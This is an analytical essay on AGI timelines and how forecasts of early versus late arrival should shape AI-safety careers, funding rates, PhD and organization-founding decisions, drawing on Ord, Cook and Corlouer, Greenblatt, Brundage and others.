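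Readers can miss a warning that is too heavily qualified. *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?* (Wennerberg, 2026) gives the example of Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher who estimated about a 20 percent chance that misaligned AI would make normal life impossible within a year, but said so in the middle of a long post full of qualifications. When Wennerberg asked at a book talk why campaigners against data centers had so little to do with those who fear extinction, the audience laughed. Laughter at one event for a critic of the technology industry is weak evidence about the public, but it suggests that shorter forecasts don't persuade people who already distrust the forecasters.

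Campaigners can also warn about AI without predicting an early date. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner said that if AGI were possible at any time in even the next 30 years, "We should have a lot of people working on this." A warning like Toner's would still hold if 2027 passed uneventfully. It supports research, testing and training regulators, but gives governments little reason to stop frontier development this year. Campaigners who want that have to discuss the near-term probability of AGI and accept some risk to their reputation.

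### Short timelines as a reason to race

A more serious charge is that warnings about AGI have brought it closer. Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, argues that activists who wanted to slow AI have only accelerated it and are on track to do so again. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, makes a similar complaint and also thinks the projections behind the warnings were badly wrong. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to accelerate the industry.

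Campos had described one way this could happen. A government hears that AGI is powerful and dangerous, concludes that China must not build a bad one, and hurries to build a safe one first. AI companies can reason the same way about less careful competitors. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) see this reasoning as resting on an assumption, shared by people who fear AI and people who promote it, that its development is inevitable. That is unfair to Elmore, who campaigns for a pause because she thinks people can stop AI development. It better describes those who join the race because they expect someone else to win otherwise.

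It is hard to tell how much the warnings mattered. A science fiction writer who argued with Campos in 2022 doubted that public discussion would change much, because anyone able to build AGI was probably already trying. Companies also had commercial reasons to build better models. The critics argue persuasively that warnings can encourage a race, but AI might have advanced almost as quickly without the warnings.

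Short timelines were not just a sales pitch. Todd found that over 18 months AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that a reader who expected their six-month predictions to take six to 18 months would have done well. But an accurate forecast can still be an excuse for racing, and racing may then help make the forecast come true.

This harm is greater if AGI is near. Suppose a warning attracts enough investment to bring AGI forward by six months. People would lose half their remaining time to prepare if AGI would otherwise have arrived in a year, but only 2.5 percent if it would have arrived in 20 years. Lost credibility is most harmful if AGI comes late, so a badly judged warning can do harm on either timeline.

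Long timelines can also be an excuse to avoid regulation. Sacks and Krishnan dismissed the danger in 2025 because they thought AGI wasn't imminent. Companies that expect AGI soon can instead argue that they have no time to slow down. What people expect AGI to do may matter more than when they expect it to arrive. A government that thinks AGI will give its owner a decisive advantage has a reason to race, and one that thinks the owner will lose control of it has a reason to stop, provided its rivals can see the danger too.

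## How should careers and money be divided between early and late arrival?

A government has to choose one policy for AGI, but people and funders working on AI safety can divide their effort. Some can prepare for AGI in 2027 while others start projects that will take ten years. Nanda wants a portfolio like this, and expects that different probabilities of early and late arrival would change it only a little. Toby Ord argues for one more fully in *Broad Timelines*, his 2026 essay for Forethought.

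### Why disagreement calls for broad timelines

Ord gives weight to both early and late dates mainly because experts disagree. Anyone who is sure of a narrow range of years must think that many equally well-informed people are wrong, although in disagreements between equals the other side is right about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, so no one person can judge all their evidence, and most of them are very uncertain. Ord cites leading forecasts that the research group Epoch AI collected in 2023, in which every middle 80 percent range was at least 50 years wide.

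Ord thinks one reasonable way to form a broad timeline is to mix the forecasts of experts who disagree. Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at over 50 percent, and Ege Erdil puts it at about 20 percent, so the average is at least 35 percent. A broad timeline can therefore include a high near-term probability, though Ord's own estimate is lower, at about one in five for transformative AI within five years.

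Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast into US presidential terms to show how much uncertainty a single date leaves out. The forecast gave a 28 percent chance of arrival in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent later. Although the next term was the most likely, a planner who prepared only for that term would have had a 65 percent chance of being wrong, according to the forecast.

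Toby Ord thinks governments pay far too little attention to early AGI. He worries that people in AI safety may have gone beyond hedging against it and started betting on it, though he admits nobody can easily see everything they are working on. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, asked him what officials should do. Ord compared them to the leaders of a town near a volcano that some experts expect to erupt within a year and others in ten years or more. The town can't build earthworks to divert the lava in one year, so it needs an evacuation plan. But it should also start on the earthworks so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes late.

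People who prepare for late AGI also have to plan for a different world. By 2035 the United States will have had two more presidential elections, and other companies may lead the field. Ord therefore advises them to be wary of tailoring plans to today's leaders or compromising their values to please those leaders. For example, he told Wiblin that building a European alternative to American AI would be pointless if AGI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

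Many valuable projects, such as founding a research field, building a movement or rising to a senior post in government, take years to produce results. In 2009, Ord and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told Ord he was trying to start a field called AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. These cases show how much slow projects can achieve, but not how often they succeed, because Ord chose them knowing that they had worked and that AGI hadn't arrived first.

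### A book with a one in five chance of being too late

After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival, Ord thought AGI was too close for him to write another. He now thinks he gave that worry too much weight. He estimates that a book needs about five years to have much effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and reach readers. If the book would be worth *V* with no deadline, and there is a one in five chance that transformative AI arrives first, its expected value is

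0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × *V* = 0.8*V*.

This estimate treats the book as worthless if AI arrives within five years and fully valuable if it arrives any later. But a book's influence usually builds over time. Ord still meets people who work on large risks because they read *The Precipice*. If the benefits came evenly over years six to fifteen, and the chance of transformative AI stayed the same every year, the book would keep about 65 percent of its value instead of 80 percent. It would keep more if the author's talks and drafts did some good before publication, or if people could still use its ideas after AI had transformed society.

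The author also has to consider other uses of the time. A policy paper that took one year to have an effect would keep about 96 percent of its value, so on Ord's simple calculation the book would have to be about 1.2 times as valuable as the paper to be the better choice. Ord adds that safety work is probably more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. If neglect doubled the value of the paper but not of the book, the 1.2 would rise to 2.4.

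After allowing for these effects, Ord guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce results should stick with it about half the time, since a person's best option is often several times better than the next. He told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20 or even 50 percent of its expected value, but that having 10 or 100 times the impact would easily make up for this. However, few people can know in advance that they have found such a project.

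Ord also warned against choosing the plan that people would regret least. An author whose book came out too late might feel like a "chump", but writing it could still have been the right choice given what the author knew. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt expected the same feeling to discourage people from preparing for early AI. If AI had a 1 percent chance of arriving within two decades, anyone who spent those 20 years preparing for it would have a 99 percent chance of seeming to have wasted them. Fear of looking foolish can therefore discourage people from preparing for either early or late AGI, depending on which their colleagues expect.

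### Why people who agree should do different things

Ord thinks a community should cover every plausible arrival date, but no individual needs to. People who can achieve something now should continue, and those with a rare chance to build an institution or gain influence over ten years shouldn't give it up. He worries that someone will pick one date, treat it as certain and encourage everyone else to bet on it.

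In a simple model, 100 equally able people can prepare for either early or late AGI, and each doubling of the number preparing for one adds the same amount to the chance of success. If the work does equal good in both cases, the best division matches the probabilities. At a 15 percent chance of early AGI, 15 people should prepare for it, and at 50 percent, 50 should.

Those divisions are far apart, so Nanda's claim that his portfolio would hardly change doesn't hold in this model. But people with the two forecasts might still agree about what to do next. They would disagree only if the number of people preparing for early AGI was between 15 and 50. Below that range, both forecasts would imply that more people should prepare for it, and above it, both would imply that some should leave that work.

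If 30 people are preparing for early AGI and 70 for late AGI, and the chance of early AGI is 50 percent, the next person does about 2.3 times as much good by joining the 30. If the chance is 15 percent, the next person does about 2.4 times as much good by joining the 70. But someone who is three times as good at one kind of work should do that work on either forecast. A talent for building institutions, for example, might give someone that advantage in late work. The forecast changes the best choice only for people without such a strong advantage, so it can matter very little to many members of a community even when it matters a great deal to the community as a whole.

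Alex Lawsen, then a careers adviser at 80,000 Hours, defended a claim close to Nanda's in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* (2023). Lawsen argued that a person's fit for a particular doctorate matters much more than when AGI will arrive. A commenter agreed that fit matters, but wanted the community to estimate how many of its members should take doctorates. If AGI now seems nearer, that number has probably fallen, and applicants should need a better fit than before. Lawsen doubted that central planning is a good way to allocate talent. But people can notice which kinds of work have too few applicants without a central planner.

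Another commenter on *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines* thought people should act as if timelines were shorter than they are, because the community can have more impact if AGI comes soon. Someone who gave equal chances to AGI arriving within ten years, in the medium term and much later might want 70 percent of people to work on the first case and 15 percent on each of the others. In the simple model, that division would be right if work did about 4.7 times as much good when AGI came early as in either other case. Ryan Greenblatt also thinks most people should focus on early AGI, for similar reasons.

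How much a person can do before AGI arrives depends partly on their seniority. In May 2026, Benjamin Todd described three futures to Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, ranging from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. Todd thought that not everyone needs to bet on the earliest date, partly because a new graduate has far less influence today than a senior official. The official could affect a decision next year, while the graduate may have to choose between a small contribution now and a larger one later.

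### Three models of timing

Long before AGI seemed close, writers on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) studied when people should work to reduce it. Ord set out the main considerations, without equations, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His reason for waiting was nearsightedness. Early researchers can't see distant dangers clearly, so they may work on the wrong one, or on one that others would have dealt with anyway.

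Ord gave four reasons to do some things early:

- If a community is heading in the wrong direction, it gains more by correcting its course sooner.
- A person or organization that improves its skills has longer to use them.
- Money can earn interest and supporters can recruit others, so early effort can multiply.
- Some research consists of steps that people must take in order, as builders finish one story of a skyscraper before starting the next.

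Ord assumed that most of the danger was decades away. He cited a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 percent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among leading AI researchers. He concluded that people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction, learning and growing, and leave most research on specific dangers until later. Direct research in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, while an hour spent building the movement might produce a hundred hours of later work.

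He also expected the best career advice to change over the following decades, from movement building to gaining flexible resources and finally to specialist technical work. A reader who accepts the whole argument but expects AGI within three years should do direct work now, because early investments have little time left to grow and people can already see much of what the problem will look like.

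Owen Cotton-Barratt persuaded Ord that he had left out a reason for early research, which is that only people already in the field can prepare for early AGI. Ord added it in a note. In the example of 100 people, suppose 300 more will join in time for late AGI but not for early AGI. If the chance of early AGI is 15 percent, the best division then has 60 of the original 100 preparing for it, instead of 15. If the chance is 50 percent, all 100 should prepare for it.

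In Cotton-Barratt's two models, work on early AI is more valuable if present work doesn't attract more work, and work on later AI is more valuable if it does. Both models rely on the same assumption about doublings as this example, and Cotton-Barratt warned that a different assumption could substantially change the result. Only five to eight colleagues estimated each quantity, and replacing one person's numbers with another's could reverse the ranking.

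Despite this uncertainty, Cotton-Barratt could still conclude that an unusually good opportunity to prepare for one arrival date will often be better than a typical opportunity to prepare for the other, because neither kind of work seemed better by several orders of magnitude. In the same paper, Cotton-Barratt suggested separate efforts for early and late AI instead of a single strategy for both, which is close to the portfolio Ord recommended eleven years later.

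Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, applied this kind of reasoning to money. They imagine one funder who controls all the money set aside for AI safety. Each year the funder can invest it, pay for research, or pay for influence over AI developers. If *M* is the money, *r* its rate of growth, and *x* and *y* the yearly spending on research and influence, then

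yearly change in *M* = *rM* − *x* − *y*.

With their preferred values, the stock of useful research *R* changes by

*x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*.

Doubling the research budget produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and about 3 percent of existing research goes out of date each year. Influence loses its value much faster, halving in about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

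Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. The chance of success, *Q*, follows an S-shaped curve: extra preparation helps little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder chooses a spending plan to maximize

∫ *p*(*t*) *Q*(*t*) *e*^(−0.02*t*) *dt*,

where *p*(*t*) describes how likely AGI is to arrive at time *t*. The last factor reduces the value of later success by about 2 percent a year, mainly because another catastrophe might happen first.

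The table shows the best average spending for 2022–2030 as a share of the funder's money. The second column is calculated from the curves fitted to each timeline.

| Median date for AGI | Implied chance by 2030 | If safety is easy | If it is of medium difficulty | If it is hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 25% a year | 30% a year | 35% a year |
| 2040 | About 23% | 18% a year | 12% a year | 8% a year |
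| 2050 | About 9% | 15% a year | 10% a year | 5–6.5% a year |

A shorter timeline raises the best spending rate at every level of difficulty, but by much more if safety is hard. The funder gains little by saving if AGI is probably near, but if it is far off, the funder can save until there is enough money to reach the point where extra spending makes the most difference.

Cook and Corlouer also asked when someone who expects early AGI should still save for late AGI because the early case seems hopeless. This resembles Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's advice to work on problems that will take 20 to 50 years. In their model, saving for late AGI is only occasionally the best plan. The chance of success must be very low now but rise steeply after a few decades of preparation, other catastrophes must be unlikely, and influence must either stay affordable or not matter much.

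These rates are less reliable than they look. Cook wrote of his estimates for the model's many inputs, "I've spent at least five minutes thinking about each, sometimes no more." The model largely leaves out research by people the funder doesn't pay, and it assumes that spending can't delay AGI. The starting sum also turned out to be too high, because Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune made up more than half of the wealth behind it and his company collapsed the month after publication. In the model, a funder with less money should spend a smaller share of it and save for longer.

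Cook later let nearly all the inputs vary at random and looked for a spending rate that did well on average. The best constant rate was 4 to 6 percent a year. With one change of rate allowed, the best plan was about 8 percent until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These rates are much lower than the 30 percent for a 2030 median, but above the 3 percent or less that Cook estimated funders were spending. The results are stronger evidence that funders were spending too slowly in 2022 than they are for any particular rate today.

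### A doctorate or immediate work

The next three decisions all take about five years to produce results, so the relevant near-term probability is that of AGI within five years. The calculations compare a 15 percent chance with a 50 percent chance, assume the same chance in every year, and treat work done after AGI as worthless. As Lawsen noted, the last assumption is too harsh. It makes slow projects look worse than they are.

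Lawsen made a similar calculation in early 2023 from a Metaculus forecast, which gave a 41 percent chance that AGI would arrive after January 2029 and a 9 percent chance that it had already arrived. If it had not, a six-year delay would keep 41/91, or 45 percent, of a career's value. The delay would be worthwhile if it made the person a little more than twice as effective. Lawsen warned against taking the forecast literally, and pointed out that a doctorate isn't a pure delay because students do research. Collin Burns, for example, was only in his second year when he produced work that Lawsen thought clearly useful.

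The table shows how much a five-year doctorate must multiply a person's yearly impact over the following 15 years to be as good as starting work now.

| Assumption | 15% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| The student does no useful work | 1.46 | 2.14 |
| The student does half as much as in a job | 1.23 | 1.57 |
| The same, but work is worth 15% more for each year earlier it happens | 1.74 | 2.53 |

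The last row comes from an objection to Lawsen's calculation. A commenter argued that when a field is growing, a year of work does perhaps 10 to 20 percent more good for each year earlier it comes. Lawsen replied that other effects favor waiting, since people will understand AGI better just before it arrives and experienced researchers may become more useful as newcomers need guidance. A doctorate also takes the place of a person's least experienced years of work rather than their best ones.

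Raising the probability of early arrival from 15 to 50 percent changes whether some people should do a doctorate. On the assumptions in the second row, someone whom a doctorate would make 1.4 times as effective should do one at 15 percent but go straight to work at 50 percent. Levin assumed the same gain in the master's degree example in Multiplier. Someone who would become three times as effective, perhaps because their chosen career requires a doctorate, should do one at either probability.

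Many people interested in AI safety should probably not do a PhD, whether early AGI is likely or unlikely. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* argues that employers in machine learning and AI safety care about applicants' ability to do good work, not their degrees. It recommends direct work to people who mainly want skills or credibility. Academic researchers may also have less access to the most advanced models, which matters more if AGI will resemble those models.

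A student at 50 percent could also start a doctorate and leave if AGI began to look closer, since it is easier to drop out of a program than to join one. But this helps only if the warning comes early enough, because a student who learns that AGI has already arrived has no time left to change plans. Someone who goes to work first can still apply to a doctoral program after learning that AGI is far away.

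### Giving now or investing

The same change in probability can reverse a small donor's choice between giving now and investing to give later. Cook and Corlouer put the historical return on shares in large American companies at about 8.5 percent a year, which would turn $1,000 into about $1,500 in five years. If the money is useless once AGI arrives, the investment's expected value is about $1,280 with a 15 percent chance of AGI in that time and $750 with a 50 percent chance. The donor should invest if the chance is below about one in three and give now if it is higher.

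That comparison assumes that a dollar will buy equally useful work in five years. If the work loses about 8 percent or more of its value each year, because other donors arrive and fund the best projects, giving now is better at any probability of early arrival. If the invested money grows by 20 percent a year, waiting is better even when that probability is 50 percent. Some donors with shares in AI companies may expect growth like that, but their shares could be worth most just before AGI, when they have the least time to spend the money well.

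Large funders must choose how fast to spend, because giving everything away at once would waste much of it. In Cook and Corlouer's model, if safety is of medium difficulty, raising the probability of early arrival from 15 to 50 percent raises the best spending rate from about 11 to 30 percent a year. (Their probabilities cover eight years instead of five.) Both rates are far above what funders were spending in 2022. Funders at either probability would therefore have been right to speed up, and their disagreement would have mattered only after spending passed 11 percent.

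Funders who now want to spend a third of their money each year may not find enough good projects. Todd told Qureshi that METR had about 30 potentially valuable projects but only enough staff to do one or two a quarter. At that pace, METR would need four to eight years to finish them. Todd presented this as a reason to donate. More money could help METR hire, but new staff take time to find and train. Forethought expects the whole safety community to have this problem if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027.

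A funder may want to save some money for what Cook and Corlouer call a fire alarm, a period just before AGI when everyone knows it is coming. In their model, being able to spend 10 percent of the money during a six-month alarm improved the expected outcome by 36 percent. But they expected extra money to buy little research in those months, because few researchers would have the necessary access. Spending on influence might do more, especially if the funder had already decided whom to support.

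### An organization that takes five years to mature

Someone who wants to found an organization has a similar problem to Ord's author, but usually needs the organization's benefits to continue for longer. Suppose the organization achieved nothing for five years and then did the same amount of good in each of the next ten. It would keep about 73 percent of its value if the chance of AGI within five years were 15 percent, and 27 percent if that chance were 50 percent. To be better than a project with immediate benefits, it would have to be worth 1.4 times as much in the first case and 3.7 times as much in the second.

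As Ord says, an organization worth ten times as much as the alternative passes both tests. But new organizations often fail for reasons unrelated to AI. If this one had only a one in four chance of success, its expected value would be 2.5 times that of the alternative before allowing for AGI. A founder at 15 percent should then go ahead, but one at 50 percent shouldn't.

The founder's choice also depends on what others are doing. Even at 50 percent, half the people in the simple model should be preparing for late AGI. If almost everyone else has moved to emergency work, a new institution may be several times as valuable as usual, and someone with a rare talent for building institutions may be the best person to build it.

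Founders can also change the plan so that less of its value depends on AGI coming late. Suppose the organization could deliver a third of its benefits in the first two years, perhaps by advising regulators before it had trained a large staff. With a 50 percent chance of AGI within five years, the organization would then have to be worth only 2.1 times as much as the immediate project, instead of 3.7 times. The organization with a one in four chance of success would be worth founding after all.

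## When should a new forecast change what people do?

The founder in the last example may not know whether the chance of AGI within five years is closer to 15 or 50 percent. A better forecast could then prevent an expensive mistake, but only if the founder would go ahead at one figure and not at the other.

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after learning something instead of before. For a study with several possible results *r*, it is

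∑ *P*(*r*) *V*(*r*) − *V*₀,

where *P*(*r*) is the chance of each result, *V*(*r*) is the expected value of the best action after that result, and *V*₀ is the expected value of the best action without the study. If the same action is best after every result, the study is worth nothing, however accurate it is.

Suppose a researcher puts the chance of early AGI at 20 percent and is choosing between the emergency plan (A) and the general monitoring method (B). A becomes the better choice above about 29 percent. A study that will move the estimate to either 15 or 25 percent can't affect the choice. Another study has a one in four chance of raising the estimate to 50 percent and will otherwise lower it to 10. After the higher result, the researcher would switch to A and gain 1.75, so the study is worth a quarter of that, or about 0.44. (The unit is the effort that either action takes.)

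| Estimate before the study | Possible estimates after it | Value of the study |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% or 25%, equally likely | 0 |
| 20% | 10% (three chances in four) or 50% (one in four) | 0.44 |
| 20% | Certainty that AGI comes soon, or that it comes late | 1.2 |
| 29% | 24% or 34%, equally likely | 0.2 |
| 60% | 55% or 65%, equally likely | 0 |

One forecast can also help everyone who faces the same choice. If 100 researchers were choosing between A and B, and the hundredth could do as much good as the first, the study worth 0.44 to one of them would be worth 44 to the group. So a community can have good reason to pay a few forecasters even if most of its members would waste their time making their own forecasts.

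People who have already started a project also lose something by leaving it. If that loss is 1 unit, someone working on B should move to A only when the chance of early AGI rises above 41 percent, and someone working on A should move to B only when it falls below about 18 percent.

### Fifteen years or six

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, who had been publishing his own work on timelines, argued that moderate differences in timelines, such as a median of 15 years rather than six, don't matter much for deciding what to do. He made an exception for very short timelines. If the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rose from 20 to 50 percent, he thought this should potentially make a substantial difference to strategy.

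A and B give the same result. If the chance is the same every year, those medians correspond to three-year chances of 13 and 29 percent. The researcher would go from preferring B to finding the two about equal, and so would lose almost nothing by keeping the old plan. A move from 20 to 50 percent makes A clearly better, even for someone who would lose a whole unit by switching.

Greenblatt's example works less well for slow projects. Suppose a project needs 20 years. On the same assumption, the chance that AGI won't have arrived by then is 40 percent if the median is 15 years but only 10 percent if it is six, so the project is worth four times as much on the longer timeline.

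Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raised this kind of objection after Mowshowitz endorsed Greenblatt's view in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025). Several funders had told Benson-Tilsen that AGI was coming too soon for genetic research on raising human intelligence to matter. He guessed they might mean a 90 percent chance of AGI within 20 years, and argued that their decision should depend heavily on whether the figure was 90 or 40 percent. At 40 percent, a 20-year project would be six times as likely to finish before AGI as at 90 percent.

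Greenblatt allowed that fairly precise forecasts help some people already working on safety to rank their projects, though he considered this a niche use. He also thought policy advocates should care about the chance of very powerful AI under the current US administration.

He advised everyone else to leave most disagreements about dates alone until AGI seemed very near, for example when the chance of it within two years passed 25 percent. Then, he thought, they should try hard to convince others. Until that point, he considered it much more important to argue about how fast AI would improve once it became very capable.

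This advice assumes there will be some warning. Someone who expects a single algorithmic advance to produce AGI suddenly might not reach 25 percent until it was too late to act. Greenblatt replied that such a person has even less reason to argue about dates and should instead tell people that AI could arrive quickly and unexpectedly.

One reader thought the main purpose of timeline research was to build models that people can update quickly, since without a model they may not know which facts to watch. The AI Futures Project's response to METR's report in November 2026 supports this view, as the project could quickly turn the figures into new forecast dates because it already had a model. Another reader pointed out that median forecasts of 10 and 100 years call for different plans, and Greenblatt's example is consistent with that.

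### After the November forecasts

The November 2026 forecasts moved by about as much as Greenblatt had in mind. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gave a 50 percent chance that AI research would be fully automated before 2029. In November, Lifland and colleagues all considered this likely to happen during 2027.

For Kokotajlo, the news may have changed little about which kind of project to prefer. At 50 percent, he was already well above the 29 percent threshold, so with the invented values he would have chosen A in August too. But there is now less time to finish it. An emergency plan that needs 18 months was reasonable in August and may be too slow now.

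The news matters more to people who had put the chance at 15 or 20 percent, and how much they should change their estimate depends on how much they trust each forecaster. Suppose someone reads the AI Futures Project's "likely" as 60 percent, takes a weighted average of that and Ege Erdil's 20 percent, and treats the milestones in the two forecasts as the same. The combined chance passes 29 percent if the AI Futures Project gets about a quarter of the weight, and 41 percent, enough to justify the costly switch, if it gets a little over half.

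Much of the change rests on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, though METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one. If AI accounts for 80 percent of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, an assumption that reproduces the forecasters' figure of 1.7, that range implies that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.2 to 2.4. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modeling errors, but thought these very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

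The same group's forecasts have also moved in both directions. In mid-2025, one of the people behind *AI 2027* reported timelines about a year longer than they had been 12 months earlier. By April 2026, according to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Someone who changed jobs after each update would have lost a lot of time. That is a reason to require a larger change before switching, but it doesn't imply that the next correction will be toward later dates. When Todd wrote in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, many readers accused him of believing company hype, but his projections for the end of 2026 turned out to be too slow.

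Greenblatt advised arguing about timelines once the chance of full automation within two years passes 25 percent. Anyone who accepts the new forecasts thinks full automation is likely in 2027, which puts the chance well above that. On his advice, they should now be trying to persuade people who disagree.

### The case against timeline research in 2022

Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, argued in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022) that people were probably putting too much effort into timelines. He wrote that the most useful result of this research was to show that AGI this century was a serious possibility, and that this had already been achieved. Surveys, books and official reports now supported that claim, and he thought slightly better evidence would not persuade the people who still rejected it. He also argued that governments could act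 without a consensus.

He also doubted that advance knowledge helps people prepare. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images, partly because they knew what OpenAI and others were working on. But this confidence "didn't help us prepare *that* much". People still had to be there when the systems appeared, to study risks that nobody could have foreseen and to coordinate with other organizations.

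Brundage accepted that AGI in one year and AGI in 100 years would call for different actions. Within a more reasonable range of dates, he thought people should do much the same things, such as assessing risks more rigorously, getting serious regulation started and bringing competent people into companies and governments. In about a decade of AI policy work, he had seen few cases where more confidence about dates would have helped much. He also worried that too much speculation could damage the reputation of effective altruism, though he called this his weakest argument.

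One commenter said it had been useful to learn whether the chance of AGI by 2050 was 1 percent or at least 10 percent, but much less useful to learn whether it was one third or two thirds. The commenter cared even less whether the forecast was 15 percent by 2030 and 50 percent by 2050, or 30 percent by 2030 and 80 percent by 2050.

The first distinction can determine whether someone should work on AI safety at all, but the last may not even settle a choice between two projects. At 30 percent, staying with B would lose only 0.05 compared with switching to A. But another reader asked about the difference between even odds by 2050 and even odds by 2027, which the commenter's examples had left out. That gap may have looked extreme in 2022, but by late 2026 forecasters disagreed by about that much.

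Funding decisions were a harder case for Brundage. One reader argued that doubling the chance of AGI within ten years doubles the chance that anyone will use what a donor pays for, which justifies spending twice as much for the same result. This could decide whether a project that would use up nearly all of effective altruism's funds was worthwhile. Brundage at first doubted that such projects existed. After the reader mentioned investing in an AI company and developing protective equipment against pandemics, Brundage conceded that funding a company could depend more on timelines than policy work did. He said he would probably mention it as a prominent counterexample if he rewrote the post.

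Forecasts could also help technical researchers choose problems. One researcher guessed that 25 to 50 percent of AI safety researchers would find better timelines quite useful for this, since timelines determine how long they have to do the work.

In *Why AGI Timeline Research/Discourse Might Be Overrated*, Brundage said he would reconsider if he saw several cases of people sensibly changing their plans because of timeline research, or realistic examples of different dates leading to very different policies. People who now choose direct work over a long degree may be examples of the first, but many were probably reacting to the AI systems they could use rather than to timeline research.

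The most valuable research today would test assumptions that could move a forecast by decades. According to *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, the AI Futures Project's model is highly sensitive to how much easier or harder each doubling of AI's time horizon is than the last. Changing that one quantity can move the forecast date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050, and researchers have little data on it.

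The forecasters shared this concern, and in August 2026 Lifland and colleagues described two other methods. One is based on revenue, and the other, which they prefer, is based on how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. For the second, they estimate how quickly the extra speed doubles. If AI made engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed would be 0.5, and the next three doublings would make them 2, 3 and 5 times as fast. The forecasters extend this series until it reaches the level they expect of an Automated Coder. Comparing the results of different methods is more likely to change a decision than calculating any one result to more decimal places.

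### What Elmore and Levin disagreed about

In April 2025, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US made a complaint similar to Brundage's in *Enough about AI timelines*. She argued that people already knew enough to choose interventions that don't depend on every small update.

Elmore had seen people abandon projects that might peak in 2029, spend a few months looking for something faster, and find something worse. They treated the median date as a deadline and overlooked both the good a project does before its peak and the possibility that AGI comes later. Some members of her own movement thought protests took too long to build and wanted to try to go viral on social media instead. She replied that the protests had an impact all along, including by attracting attention on social media.

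Trevor Levin, who later proposed weighting dates by when people will make the important decisions, agreed that planning around a median is a mistake. But Levin strongly disagreed that people already knew enough, and listed choices that depend on when those decisions will come. The table adds what each possible timing would favor.

| Choice | If the main decisions come before 2029 | If they come later |
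|---|---|---|
| Whom to persuade | The current US administration and people who can work with it | Both parties, since either could be in office |
| Whether to speak publicly now | Decision-makers may remember today's arguments | They may have forgotten, so research and recruiting become relatively more useful |
| Whether to study first | A student may miss the decisions | New skills have time to pay off |
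| When to spend money | Soon | Saving some of it makes more sense |
| Whether to study current models | The most important AI will probably resemble them | It may work quite differently |

Most people could make these choices with a rough estimate of how likely the decisions are to come before January 2029, when the next presidential term begins. None of them requires knowing the month. Elmore's advice to ignore small updates fits this, and Todd, replying to her, also opposed adjusting plans from month to month. But Todd thought timelines had shortened enough between 2022 and 2024 for many effective altruists to reconsider their plans, because general movement building had become less attractive than direct work on AI.

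Elmore replied to Levin that timelines are a poor tool for persuasion, because they create panic and invite people to quibble with the forecast instead of facing the evidence. Levin thought a specific forecast could also help people who vaguely felt that disaster was inevitable. Some models gave later dates than people were hearing from AI companies and at San Francisco Bay Area parties.

Elmore's own campaign may depend on timing more than she acknowledged. One reader said anyone working on a pause would need to know how soon a frightening AI incident might change public opinion, and how fast to use limited money and staff. Another asked about researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when AI was improving fastest. Elmore called trying to time this "too galaxy-brained", and expected PauseAI to gain influence by campaigning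 rather than use it up.

A supporter of hers cited evidence that US presidents who get laws passed become more influential. This evidence is a good reason to try for a pause that could succeed now, but we can infer little from it about a campaign that loses for several years.

### Events that would change people's plans

A probability can be a poor trigger for changing plans, because people who want to keep their plans can always adjust the number. Some participants have therefore named events or dates in advance to use as triggers instead.

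*Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in mid-2025, proposed that the AI safety community pause in January 2028 and seriously reconsider its focus on doom if the situation still felt basically as it had in 2025. The author compared this to a stop-loss order, an investor's standing instruction to sell if a price falls too far. The author suspected that emotional distress was driving some of the alarm and would make AGI seem just around the corner year after year.

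The condition for a review is loose, because the author would also want one if the evidence had become more alarming but no disaster had happened. That would cover most futures in which people survived. One reader objected that most people they knew with reasonably short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 wouldn't surprise them. Another observed that an uneventful 2028 would be evidence that superintelligence would come later, but hardly any evidence that it would be safe.

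Other replies under *Consider chilling out in 2028* suggested things that people could actually check.

| Event | Date | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| No company is willing to start building a 5-gigawatt training system | 2027–2028 | Growth in computing power is slowing earlier than expected |
| AI still doesn't learn from experience by changing its own internal weights, despite wide efforts | 2028 | This problem may take many more years |
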